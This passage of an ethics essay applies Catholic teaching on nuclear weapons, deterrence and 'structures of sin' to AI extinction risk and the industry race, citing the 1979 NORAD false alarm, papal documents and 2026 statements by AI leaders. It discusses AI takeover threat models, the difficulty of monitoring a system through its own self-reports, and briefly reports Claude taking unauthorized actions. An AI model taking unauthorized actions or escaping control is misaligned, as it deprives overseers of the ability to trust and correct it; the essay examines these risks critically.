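He concluded that nuclear weapons must be banned because of these dangers, the expense of the weapons, and the constant fear in which people were living. He wanted governments to reduce their stockpiles simultaneously, with an effective system for checking on one another. Grisez, by contrast, told the United States to disarm whatever the Soviet Union did. Each demand suits the reason behind it. Someone committing a murder has to stop at once, whether or not other murderers do. But if a policy is wrong mainly because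 it is dangerous, it matters whether giving it up alone would make everyone safer.

### The argument against first use

The American bishops made the fullest argument of this kind in their pastoral letter on war and peace. At the time, NATO expected to use small nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. This plan did not require any civilians to die, and a supporter could also say that NATO would use only a few weapons, aim them only at military targets, and be defending countries that had been invaded.

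The US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB 1983) condemned the plan anyway, almost entirely because it doubted that a nuclear war could be controlled. Expert witnesses had told the bishops that commanders in battle would probably be unable to keep a nuclear exchange limited. They would use more weapons against a wider range of targets, and civilian deaths would rise enormously. The bishops admitted that nobody could be sure what would happen, but they judged that the chances of keeping the war limited were remote and that "the danger of escalation is so great" that no one could be justified in starting a nuclear war, however small.

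The bishops were nearly as sceptical about a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack. They left the technical debate open, but asked whether leaders would know what was happening and could make extraordinarily precise decisions under stress, with fragmentary information and little time. They also asked what assurance there was that computers, which made errors in peacetime, would not make them in the middle of a war. They placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a nuclear war could stay limited. They argued that nobody had ever controlled such a war and that many witnesses doubted anyone could, so they saw no moral justification for exposing humanity to that risk.

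The bishops were not discussing AI, but their reasoning has an obvious appeal for people worried about it. Nobody has much experience of controlling a system more capable than its makers, and experts disagree about whether anyone could. If the same burden of proof applied, it would be up to a company to show in advance that it could control its system, not up to its critics to show that it couldn't. The bishops also said that the danger lay partly in "the weakness and sinfulness of human communities", not just in the technology. Even a laboratory with excellent safety procedures depends on people to follow them when they are tired and a launch is near.

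The argument is limited, though, because the bishops' absolute condemnation concerned a catastrophe they thought probable. They believed escalation was likely once someone had used a nuclear weapon, whereas managers who put the danger at one in fifty think disaster is unlikely. Deterrence, which might work for a long time and then fail once, is a better match for a smaller risk. The bishops accepted deterrence for a time and under conditions. They recalled Cardinal John Krol's 1979 statement on their behalf that deterrence might have prevented the use of nuclear weapons, but that the risk of failure remained, so governments had to negotiate reductions and eventually phase deterrence out.

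The bishops tolerated the deterrent because they believed that, for the moment, it might be the only way to prevent a nuclear attack. They also told NATO to develop other defences as quickly as possible, so that it would no longer need to threaten to use nuclear weapons first. A company that claimed the same tolerance would have to show that there was no safer way to get the promised medicines, and it would have to be working to make the risk unnecessary.

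### The false alarm of November 1979

The bishops' question about computers was not hypothetical. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack on its way. Officers at other command centres saw the same thing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though without the president. (The title refers to a story about a call that woke the national security adviser, which later records put in doubt. The alarm itself is well documented.)

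The attack was a test scenario that had somehow got into the live warning system. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers had noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers concluded that the attack was not real.

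Brown was fairly pleased. He told Carter that human judgment had overridden a computer's mistake, as the designers had intended, and that new rules about connecting the test computer had ruled out another such incident. The following June, a different fault, which the Pentagon traced to a 46-cent chip, caused two more false alarms, and bomber crews started their engines. Brown then warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another.

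According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials had drawn too much comfort from all this. He regarded false alarms as normal accidents in a complicated system, and noted that this one might have ended differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that morning or the two countries had been in a crisis. That seems fair, but the safeguards did work each time, so the record is evidence both that false alarms are dangerous and that people can catch them in time.

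The episode also shows that a nuclear war could start by accident and still involve intentional killing. If a president had believed the display and fired back, he would have been mistaken about what was in front of him, as Lamech was, but unlike Lamech he would have meant to kill people. Nobody would have intended the war, but the missiles would have worked as intended, under a plan that had been ready for years. An AI catastrophe could happen without a plan to kill people.

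### Nuclear winter

Scientists from around the world, meeting at the Vatican's invitation, wrote in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) that nuclear weapons had endangered the future of the human race, including generations not yet born. The next year, other scientists described how nuclear war might endanger even countries that no missile had hit.

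Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and some of these could merge into firestorms that carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. It would block sunlight and cool the ground, and crops could fail across the world. Science for Peace (1984), a Canadian group, told members of parliament that a major war might kill a billion people directly and that these indirect effects would be even worse. Paul Ehrlich and his co-authors, whose work the group was reporting, could not rule out human extinction.

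Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. The review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes cooling that begins within weeks, peaks two or three years after the war and affects both hemispheres, but acknowledges that some researchers consider the effects less severe. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have. The committee's own largest scenario involves 2,000. The committee did not predict the outcome of any scenario, and it stressed that every step from the explosion to the harvest adds uncertainty. A few months later, Ross (2025) reported in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists remained divided.

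A famine caused by smoke from burning cities would be an unintended effect of an intended attack, and this distinction is what matters morally. A general who burns an enemy's cities to break its will needs the people there to die. He does not need a famine in Brazil, and he would be glad if the smoke rained out over the Atlantic instead. So a nuclear war might consist of mass murder followed by an unintended catastrophe that killed far more people. Anscombe's verdict on Hiroshima applies to the murders, but the catastrophe can be condemned only through a judgment about risk.

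This gives some support to the view that nuclear ethics had to deal with unintended extinction long before AI, but it is weaker evidence that the Church had already reached a verdict on it. The American bishops published their letter in May 1983, some months before the research on nuclear winter appeared, so they cannot have relied on it. Anyone who thought that destroying cities was murder could condemn it without this research. The research matters most for judging attacks that are not murder, such as a large strike on military bases that happened to set the surrounding towns on fire.

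### Francis on possession

In November 2017, Pope Francis went further than his predecessors by firmly condemning the mere possession of nuclear weapons. *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* (Davenport, 2017) reports that this was his first such condemnation and that it extended the Church's position. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* (Francis, 2017), he first described the catastrophic effects of any use of the weapons on people and the environment. He then said that if we also consider "the risk of an accidental detonation as a result of error of any kind", both threatening to use them and possessing them deserve firm condemnation.

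Accident is a natural concern when the subject is possession. An argument from intention is hard to apply to a leader who has secretly decided never to fire, but an argument from accident applies to him easily, because a warhead could still go off by mistake. The appeal to accident may be the best single piece of evidence that Church teaching condemned people for the danger they created as well as for what they meant to do.

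Besides the risk of accident, Francis objected that the weapons serve "a mentality of fear", create a false sense of security and consume money that the poor need. The objections about fear and false security would also apply to a secret bluffer. He did not say whether the risk of accident would have been enough on its own, or how large it had to be. He repeated the condemnation at Hiroshima in 2019. In a message from the Vatican (2023) for the sixtieth anniversary of *Pacem in Terris*, he asked for ethical reflection on the "grave risks" of continuing to possess the weapons.

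His advisers at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences had meanwhile become more specific. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Preventing Nuclear War and War Against Civilian Populations* (2022) warned that weapons on high alert might be launched by accident or after someone tampered with the computers. The signatories asked governments to reduce the possibility of war by "accident, miscalculation or irrational action", and named AI and robotics among the new kinds of knowledge that were making weapons more destructive.

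### From nuclear weapons to AI

The Vatican first applied this concern to AI at any length in *Antiqua et Nova*, its note of January 2025. Paragraph 101, which mentions existential risk, says that it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It connects this danger with the Church's long-standing worry about technologies that give war "an uncontrollable destructive power".

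Their choice of precedent gives some support to the view that accident and loss of control always mattered. They took the worry about control from the nuclear tradition, when in this passage they could have cited the Council's condemnation of attacks aimed at cities instead. But the next paragraph counts against this view, because it ranks deliberate misuse as the more pressing concern. Its evidence is the history of human atrocities, which people committed on purpose.

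Paragraph 103 of the note calls for a clear stand against all uses of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". Whether this covers AI depends largely on the word "inherently". A nuclear missile threatens life by its nature. A company would say that its model does not, since almost everything people do with it is harmless. A critic would answer that a system nobody can control is dangerous whatever people do with it. The note offers little support for either argument.

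Elsewhere the document observes that people cannot always predict the effects of AI from the start, and it recommends that society respond as those effects become clearer. This advice is sensible for most technologies but poor for extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. The American bishops had started from the opposite principle on nuclear war, that prevention is the only cure.

Pope Leo XIV drew the comparison more boldly in May 2026, when he presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and called for AI to be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". An instrument is something people use, so he seems to have been thinking mainly of what the powerful might do with AI. But he also mentioned troubling accounts of weapons that hardly anyone could effectively govern, and said that "we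 cannot be careless with our most powerful technical instruments".

He did not ask anyone to abolish AI. In the same speech he told his audience not to fear it and said that it should serve everyone, as nuclear energy should. So he compared AI with nuclear technology as a whole, which can be used for good or evil. Maryann Cusimano Love, in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), stresses how much of the encyclical is about building. The encyclical's two main images are the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem by its own people, and Leo prefers the second even if the work takes longer.

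The encyclical's paragraphs on war, 192 to 198, are closer to the nuclear debate. Leo wrote there that just war theory "is now outdated", and the Catholic magazine America (2026) said that this sentence drew "inordinate attention". In the same sentence, he kept the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense" and complained that people had used the theory to justify any kind of war. The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* therefore interprets him as calling for the theory to be re-examined, partly because modern weapons are so destructive.

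The rule against killing civilians does not depend on just war theory. Anscombe and Grisez derived it from the ban on murder, which applies in peacetime too. So even if Leo had rejected the whole theory, the rule would survive, and there would still be a nuclear verdict to apply to AI. Leo distrusts governments' confidence that they can fight a modern war within moral limits, and the bishops had expressed the same distrust when they asked whether a nuclear war could stay small.

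In the same paragraphs, he denies that nuclear deterrence is indispensable, which leaves less room for the American bishops' temporary acceptance of it. He also rules out entrusting irreversible decisions to machines. This would forbid systems like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. If Perimeter lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could send up rockets whose signals would launch the remaining missiles. In 1979, people had the authority to disbelieve a computer, but Perimeter left very little for such people to do.

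A rule against entrusting decisions to machines would apply to a government that put an AI system in charge of its missiles, and perhaps to a company that let one run a power grid without supervision. It does not obviously apply to the builders of a misaligned system that takes control nobody gave it, because they failed to prevent the system from killing but did not entrust it with that decision.

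None of these documents contains a worked-out theory of unintended extinction. Such a theory would have to specify how likely a disaster must be before exposing people to it is wrong, whether any benefit could justify the danger, and who is at fault when thousands of people each contributed a little. Apart from some criticism of competition, the Church's statements on AI leave these questions open. They do show that popes and their advisers consider the danger serious and readily think of nuclear weapons when they discuss it.

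### Whether accident only made a wicked weapon worse

A defender of the AI companies can object that nearly all of this is about weapons. An accidental detonation is dreadful because engineers built the bomb to destroy a city, and a false alarm is dangerous because missiles stand ready to answer a real one. On this reading, the risk of accident added to the guilt of people who were already threatening murder, but would not have made innocent people guilty. Similarly, being drunk makes it worse to point a loaded gun at a neighbour, but doing so is wrong even when sober. AI companies, by contrast, are making something to answer questions, write software and find medicines.

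The documents give the objection some support. The American bishops said they had deliberately made noncombatant immunity their "first word" on the use of nuclear weapons. Francis introduced accidents with the word "also", and the Arms Control Association's *Pope Francis Condemns Possession of Nuclear Weapons* lists accident as only one of several reasons he gave. The treatment of nuclear power supports the objection more strongly. In 2022, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences counted the destruction of nuclear power plants, "intentional or unintentional", among the acute risks of the time. Yet the signatories accepted the danger of accident where the purpose was good. They asked governments to make sure nobody diverted peaceful nuclear energy to weapons, but did not ask anyone to close the plants.

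The reply is that the argument against first use does not fit the story of the drunk. A NATO officer who fired a small nuclear weapon at invading tanks would have been attacking a legitimate target to defend a country he was entitled to defend. The bishops said that he must not fire even for that purpose, and their only reason was the danger of what might follow.

The objector can rightly reply that much of what the bishops feared was other people going on to commit murder, as frightened commanders on both sides switched from targeting tanks to targeting cities. Kavka would have called that risking deliberate killing, whereas an AI company deliberately risks killing by accident. This difference is real, but the bishops seem to have feared losing control in any form, since their letter also raised questions about computer errors, fragmentary information, radiation and famine, none of which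 involves anybody deciding to kill civilians.

Nuclear power is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because the worst accident at a power station can poison a region but cannot kill everyone. The Church's tolerance of reactors therefore suggests only that a peaceful purpose can justify a limited danger. It is hard to imagine any pope accepting cheap electricity from a reactor that had a one-in-fifty chance of ending human life. A good purpose also does not make a technology harmless. Francis spoke of the misuse of projects "originally conceived for a good cause", and Leo wrote in his encyclical that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it.

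I think the reply succeeds against the claim that only weapons can be wrong because of accidents, but it does not bring back an absolute prohibition. The bishops condemned first use because of evidence about what commanders could control, and different evidence could have changed their conclusion. The charge against an AI company also depends on evidence, and a company that proved it could control its system would have answered it. But no evidence about accuracy or safeguards could have made it right to aim at the people of Hiroshima.

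It would be hard to prove. A company's managers could start with the bishops' questions, asking whether they would know what their system was doing, whether they could decide correctly in a few minutes with incomplete information, and what they would do if the monitoring software was wrong. In 1979, NORAD officers could check a faulty display against satellites and radars that did not depend on it, but managers who rely on an AI system's own account of what it is doing have no independent source to check it against.

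## The view that the wrong lies in the race itself

The arguments so far judge one company or one government at a time, by asking what its leaders intend, what they know and how much care they take. Competition could still produce a catastrophe even if nearly everyone involved could answer those questions acceptably. In Critch and Russell's story of the automated firms, the farmland runs out without any manager having decided to let it. In the 1980s, Pope John Paul II wrote about "structures of sin", a term that can describe such situations, and he was thinking partly of the Cold War arms race.

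### How personal wrongs become a structure

John Paul used the phrase in *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (Vatican, 1987), an encyclical about why poor countries stayed poor. He blamed much of their poverty on the Cold War. Each bloc had what he called an exaggerated concern for security and tried to overtake the other with money that could have relieved poverty, and poorer nations became "cogs on a gigantic wheel". Neither bloc had to intend this harm for it to happen.

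He wrote that a world divided in this way is subject to structures of sin. Individuals introduce these structures, then strengthen them and make them hard to remove, until the structures "become the source of other sins". He thought the desire for profit and the thirst for power, each "at any price", were the attitudes typical of these structures. Nations and blocs, as well as individuals, can have these attitudes.

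An invented example shows how this could happen in AI. A laboratory cuts its safety testing from three months to two so that it can launch before a rival. The rival shortens its own tests because it would otherwise lose customers. A third laboratory opens a year later and hires people who have only seen two months of testing and consider it thorough. The first laboratory's managers plainly acted wrongly, but the third laboratory's staff may not realise that there is anything to regret.

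People in the industry describe their position similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and make AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. He also argued that the race is not inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

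John Paul rejected the literal claim that the race itself is wrong. In an earlier document, *Reconciliatio et paenitentia* (Vatican, 1984), he held that a situation or an institution cannot perform moral acts, so it cannot in itself be good or bad, and that there are always sinful people behind it. On his account, the wrong lies in what people do to start the race, keep it going and profit from it, and much of that looks harmless if we examine one person's conduct at a time.

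Leo XIV applied this way of thinking to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Paragraph 79 is about unjust systems, and paragraphs 105 to 107 are about accountability for AI and the case for slowing down. Accountability depends on pace, since a manager can hardly answer for a decision that nobody had time to examine. In paragraph 110 he described competition over AI as "armed", which helps explain why he called for AI to be "disarmed" when he presented the encyclical. The word suits a contest in which each side treats the other's progress as a threat, even if neither is building a weapon. Paragraph 209 is about researchers, who may be cooperating in something wrong without knowing it.

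### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moralists have long distinguished two ways of helping a wrongdoer. A helper cooperates formally if he shares the wrongful intention, like a neighbour who wants some of the silver and tells a burglar when the family will be away. He cooperates materially if he contributes without sharing the intention, like a shop assistant who sells the burglar a crowbar while suspecting what it is for.

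Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and he has a proportionate reason for it. The reason must be stronger if the crime is more serious, if the help is closer to it, or if the criminal could not manage without it. A taxi driver who takes a burglar to the station the day after the burglary needs very little excuse. One who takes him to the house, knowing what he plans, needs an extremely good one, such as being held at gunpoint. A helper cannot avoid formal cooperation by telling himself that he disapproves, as Anscombe said of the servant who holds the ladder.

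People can also help others do wrong by doing nothing. The *Catechism*, in the USCCB edition, teaches that we share responsibility for other people's sins if we order, advise, praise or approve them, or if we fail to disclose or hinder them when we have an obligation to do so.

Moralists usually explain these distinctions with intentional crimes, so the distinctions need some adjustment for AI. If formal cooperation required an intention to kill, almost no one at an AI company would cooperate formally. But recklessness also involves a choice to go ahead without a good enough reason. Someone who wants an untested system released and helps to release it shares that choice, so he cooperates formally in recklessness even if he hopes that nobody dies.

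### Four people in the race

All of this applies only if somebody is doing wrong. If a company has a proportionate reason for the risk it takes, the people who help it need no excuse. So suppose a leading laboratory is recklessly cutting its safety tests to stay ahead.

Its chief executive is a principal wrongdoer, because he made the decision to cut the tests. He may also be cooperating in his rivals' wrongs, since they hurry partly because he does. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, and that this works best if the company is in the lead. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one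 towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. A chief executive who would be glad to see his rivals slow down cooperates only materially in their haste. But if he lobbies, because he is winning, against a law that would slow everyone down, he chooses the haste as well as contributing to it.

A safety researcher at the same laboratory has a better case. She has no part in the decision to cut the tests, and her work makes the system less likely to kill people. Her work also helps the company to launch, because her presence reassures customers and officials. Whether she has a proportionate reason to stay depends largely on whether anyone acts on her findings. Her reason is strong if her warnings have delayed two launches, but weak if the managers have overruled her every time and still mention her team in their advertising. If she discovers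 that they are hiding a dangerous test result from the authorities, keeping quiet would itself be cooperation.

Leo's remark about researchers who do not know what they are contributing to may fit a student who improves a chip or a training method and never hears how a company uses it, but not the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, who clearly know about the danger. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. That counts in their favour, but it does not excuse whatever they do at work afterwards. Researchers also have some power when they choose an employer. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

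Most investors are less closely involved. A teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in the laboratory contributes something, but the laboratory would do the same without her, and she may not know she owns them. An investor who provides much of the money for a new data centre contributes far more. If he presses the board to launch early, he shares in the reckless choice, and his cooperation is formal. If he merely hopes for a good return, his cooperation is material, but profit alone is a weak reason for helping to endanger everyone. The potential rewards make this easy to forget. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell its shares to the public.

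A regulator builds nothing and earns nothing from the launch, so he can go wrong mainly by failing to act. In the Vatican document of 1984, John Paul included among social sins the failure of political leaders to work at improving society when they could. A regulator who has the power to stop a reckless launch, but lets it go ahead because the company has powerful friends, cooperates by not hindering it. If the law gives him no such power, he is much less to blame, though he should tell the legislators what he cannot do. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that governments ought to have this power. He expects officials' judgments to be contested because the science of assessing risk is so poor, but he still prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their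 own benefits.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The chief executive, the researcher and the investor can all defend themselves by saying that somebody worse would replace them if they stopped. The regulator can likewise say that if it stopped domestic companies, those of a hostile country would replace them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

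Defenders of the nuclear deterrent similarly argued that if the West disarmed alone, the Soviet Union would win. Grisez rejected this argument because he believed no enemy's victory could justify an intention to murder. A soldier in a firing squad may not shoot a prisoner he knows to be innocent, even if the other nine will certainly kill the prisoner anyway.

An AI developer who intends nobody's death is in a different position, because what other people will do can help to justify a risk, though it cannot excuse murder. Suppose somebody has to drive a lorry full of explosives through a town, and a drunk driver will do it if a sober one refuses. The sober driver has a good reason to accept, although he endangers the town. So the defence has a force for AI that it never had against Grisez or Anscombe.

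In another respect it is weaker than the Cold War argument. A government that kept its missiles could reasonably hope they would protect it, because it controlled where they went. An AI system that nobody can control protects nobody, including the country that builds it first. Who builds a misaligned system that could kill everyone matters only because some builders are more careful than others. Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the fear is that a tyrant will use it to rule the world, but only if the system obeys. A company that hurries to beat an authoritarian government may therefore be accepting a greater danger of extinction to reduce the danger of tyranny. That could conceivably be right, but the company should not describe it as simply making the world safer.

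A reader, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated the defence with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If a company thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it develops AI quickly, and only about 60 per cent if a rival does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

The argument that a careful company should stay in the race depends on how much its presence speeds up the others, and people who offer it seldom say how much. Imagine three companies that are equally likely to finish first. The chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if the careful one wins and 60 per cent if either of the others does. If the careful company stays, the overall chance is one third of 80 plus two thirds of 60, or about 67 per cent. If it leaves, the chance is 60 per cent, so it does better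 to stay. But suppose its presence makes every company hurry, which lowers each one's chance by ten points. Staying then gives one third of 70 plus two thirds of 50, or about 57 per cent, and the company should leave.

The figures also show how the defence could excuse everyone at once. Each of the three companies may believe that it is the careful one and that the other two are the drunk drivers, but they cannot all be right. If all three are equally careful, none of them has a worse rival to forestall. A Chinese laboratory can use the same defence, citing the Americans as the reckless ones. A company that relies on this defence therefore needs evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees is a step towards providing such evidence.

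The company must also remain more careful than its rivals. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it saw no point in keeping it while everybody else was "blazing ahead". Anthropic may still have been more careful than its rivals. But each time a company relaxes a safeguard to keep up, it loses some of its reason for being in the race.

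Even a good version of the defence justifies going only as fast as the rival makes necessary. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Fear of China therefore cannot explain a leading American laboratory's refusal to spend another month on tests. The pressure against that delay comes mostly from other American companies, and a single law could slow them all.

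Lifland believes that making the danger very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. He would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then he would go as slowly as he could without losing. This seems the right place for the defence that "someone worse will build it". It can be a proportionate reason after a serious attempt to stop everyone has failed, but a company that offers it without making such an attempt is helping to make it true.

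### Six weeks and three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and make it less likely to be misaligned. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

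The AI Futures Project put the announcement into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how far the waiting periods would postpone superintelligence.

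| Restraint | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days, for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days, for superintelligence |

A waiting period achieves more than the single delay because it applies to every new model. It still achieves fairly little, since researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but three days is less than a hundredth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop.

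The estimate supports the view that no company can remove the danger by making a modest sacrifice alone. It is weaker evidence that such sacrifices are useless, because the forecasters estimated only when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic's main purpose was to improve the next model's security and alignment, and six weeks of good work on those could make that model safer even if the date barely changed. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the company does with the time, and another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been busy with later stages of training anyway.

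The figure also does not cover what would happen if a leading company stopped altogether. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that people who expect a less careful rival to take over at once overlook how governments might react. It cites the response when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos instead of publishing it immediately, after which the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. One official's proposal is much less than an international agreement, but it suggests that restraint can have effects that a model of research speed leaves out.

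Anthropic says it wants everyone to slow down together. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. This is presumably because competition law, which normally protects the public, makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, and so may help keep the race going.

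### Whether blaming the race excuses the racers

An obvious objection is that people who blame a structure stop blaming anyone in particular. If competition made the chief executive cut the tests, he can regret the state of the industry without accepting responsibility himself. A nuclear planner could not avoid responsibility this way, because Anscombe and Grisez would have asked him what he had chosen to do.

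In the Vatican text of 1984, John Paul himself criticised a way of talking about social sin that almost abolishes personal sin by blaming "some vague entity or anonymous collectivity". He replied that every sinful situation results from many personal sins. Some people cause, support or exploit the evil, while others could limit it but do not, out of laziness or fear. He also mentioned people who take refuge in "the supposed impossibility of changing the world", which describes a careless use of the "someone worse" defence rather well. Grisez took a similar position in *Christian Moral Principles*, where he argued that shared responsibility for a social sin does not mean that nobody is guilty of it. He added that the choices behind such a sin are sometimes wrong only materially, which means roughly that the person did something wrong without being at fault.

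This answers the chief executive but leaves a harder case. John Paul traced every structure of sin to personal sins, but some races may arise without any. Suppose each of ten companies runs a small risk that would be justified if no other company were running one. Together they could create a danger that nothing justifies, although none of them has been reckless by the ordinary standard. John Paul admitted that the causes of such evils are complex and not always identifiable, and said that we can call them sins only by analogy.

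The best reply is that the ten companies stop being innocent once they know what they are doing together. Each then has to count the others' risks when it judges its own, and help look for a way out. A manager who refuses to support any agreement can no longer defend himself by saying that his own contribution was small. In the real race, more than a thousand employees have signed a public statement describing the trap, so the people who run the companies almost certainly know about it.

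John Paul also believed that changing institutions achieves little that lasts unless the people responsible for them change too. In the AI race, the reverse seems at least as important, because a chief executive could give up all desire for profit and power and delay his next model at real cost, and the forecasters would still expect dangerous capabilities within days of the original date. John Paul's remedy for the Cold War allowed for this. He called for solidarity, which he defined as a firm determination to work for the common good, and he thought it would require the two blocs to replace mutual distrust with collaboration.

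## What AI developers foresee, and whether anyone intends it

The managers in the examples so far put the chance of disaster at one in fifty and did not want anyone to die. Real developers may differ in either respect. A developer who had never thought about the danger would be negligent at most, while one who wanted humanity gone would be planning mass murder. Any judgment about the AI industry therefore depends partly on what the people in it believe and want.

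### What the people building AI have said

Some company leaders have publicly acknowledged the risk of catastrophe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

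In October 2026 Anthropic had to disclose the risks of investing in it to prospective shareholders, and its list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also thought its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies list remote risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't tell from the filing how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. But the filing makes it hard for its managers to claim later that they did not foresee the possibility.

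Some researchers inside the companies have been blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high" in remarks quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

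Paul Christiano gave a more detailed warning in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems run the world much as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as someone trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after it.

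In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few days later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers refused to take precautions that would slow them down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50 per cent if the laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). These are estimates of losing control, not of extinction, and he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. Still, the people who run OpenAI now have a colleague on the board who has said publicly that he thinks work like theirs could end in disaster within a year.

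### What the surveys measured

Prominent people who give alarming interviews may not be typical of their field. In the most informative survey, from October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. In one version of its question, it asked how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, and their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

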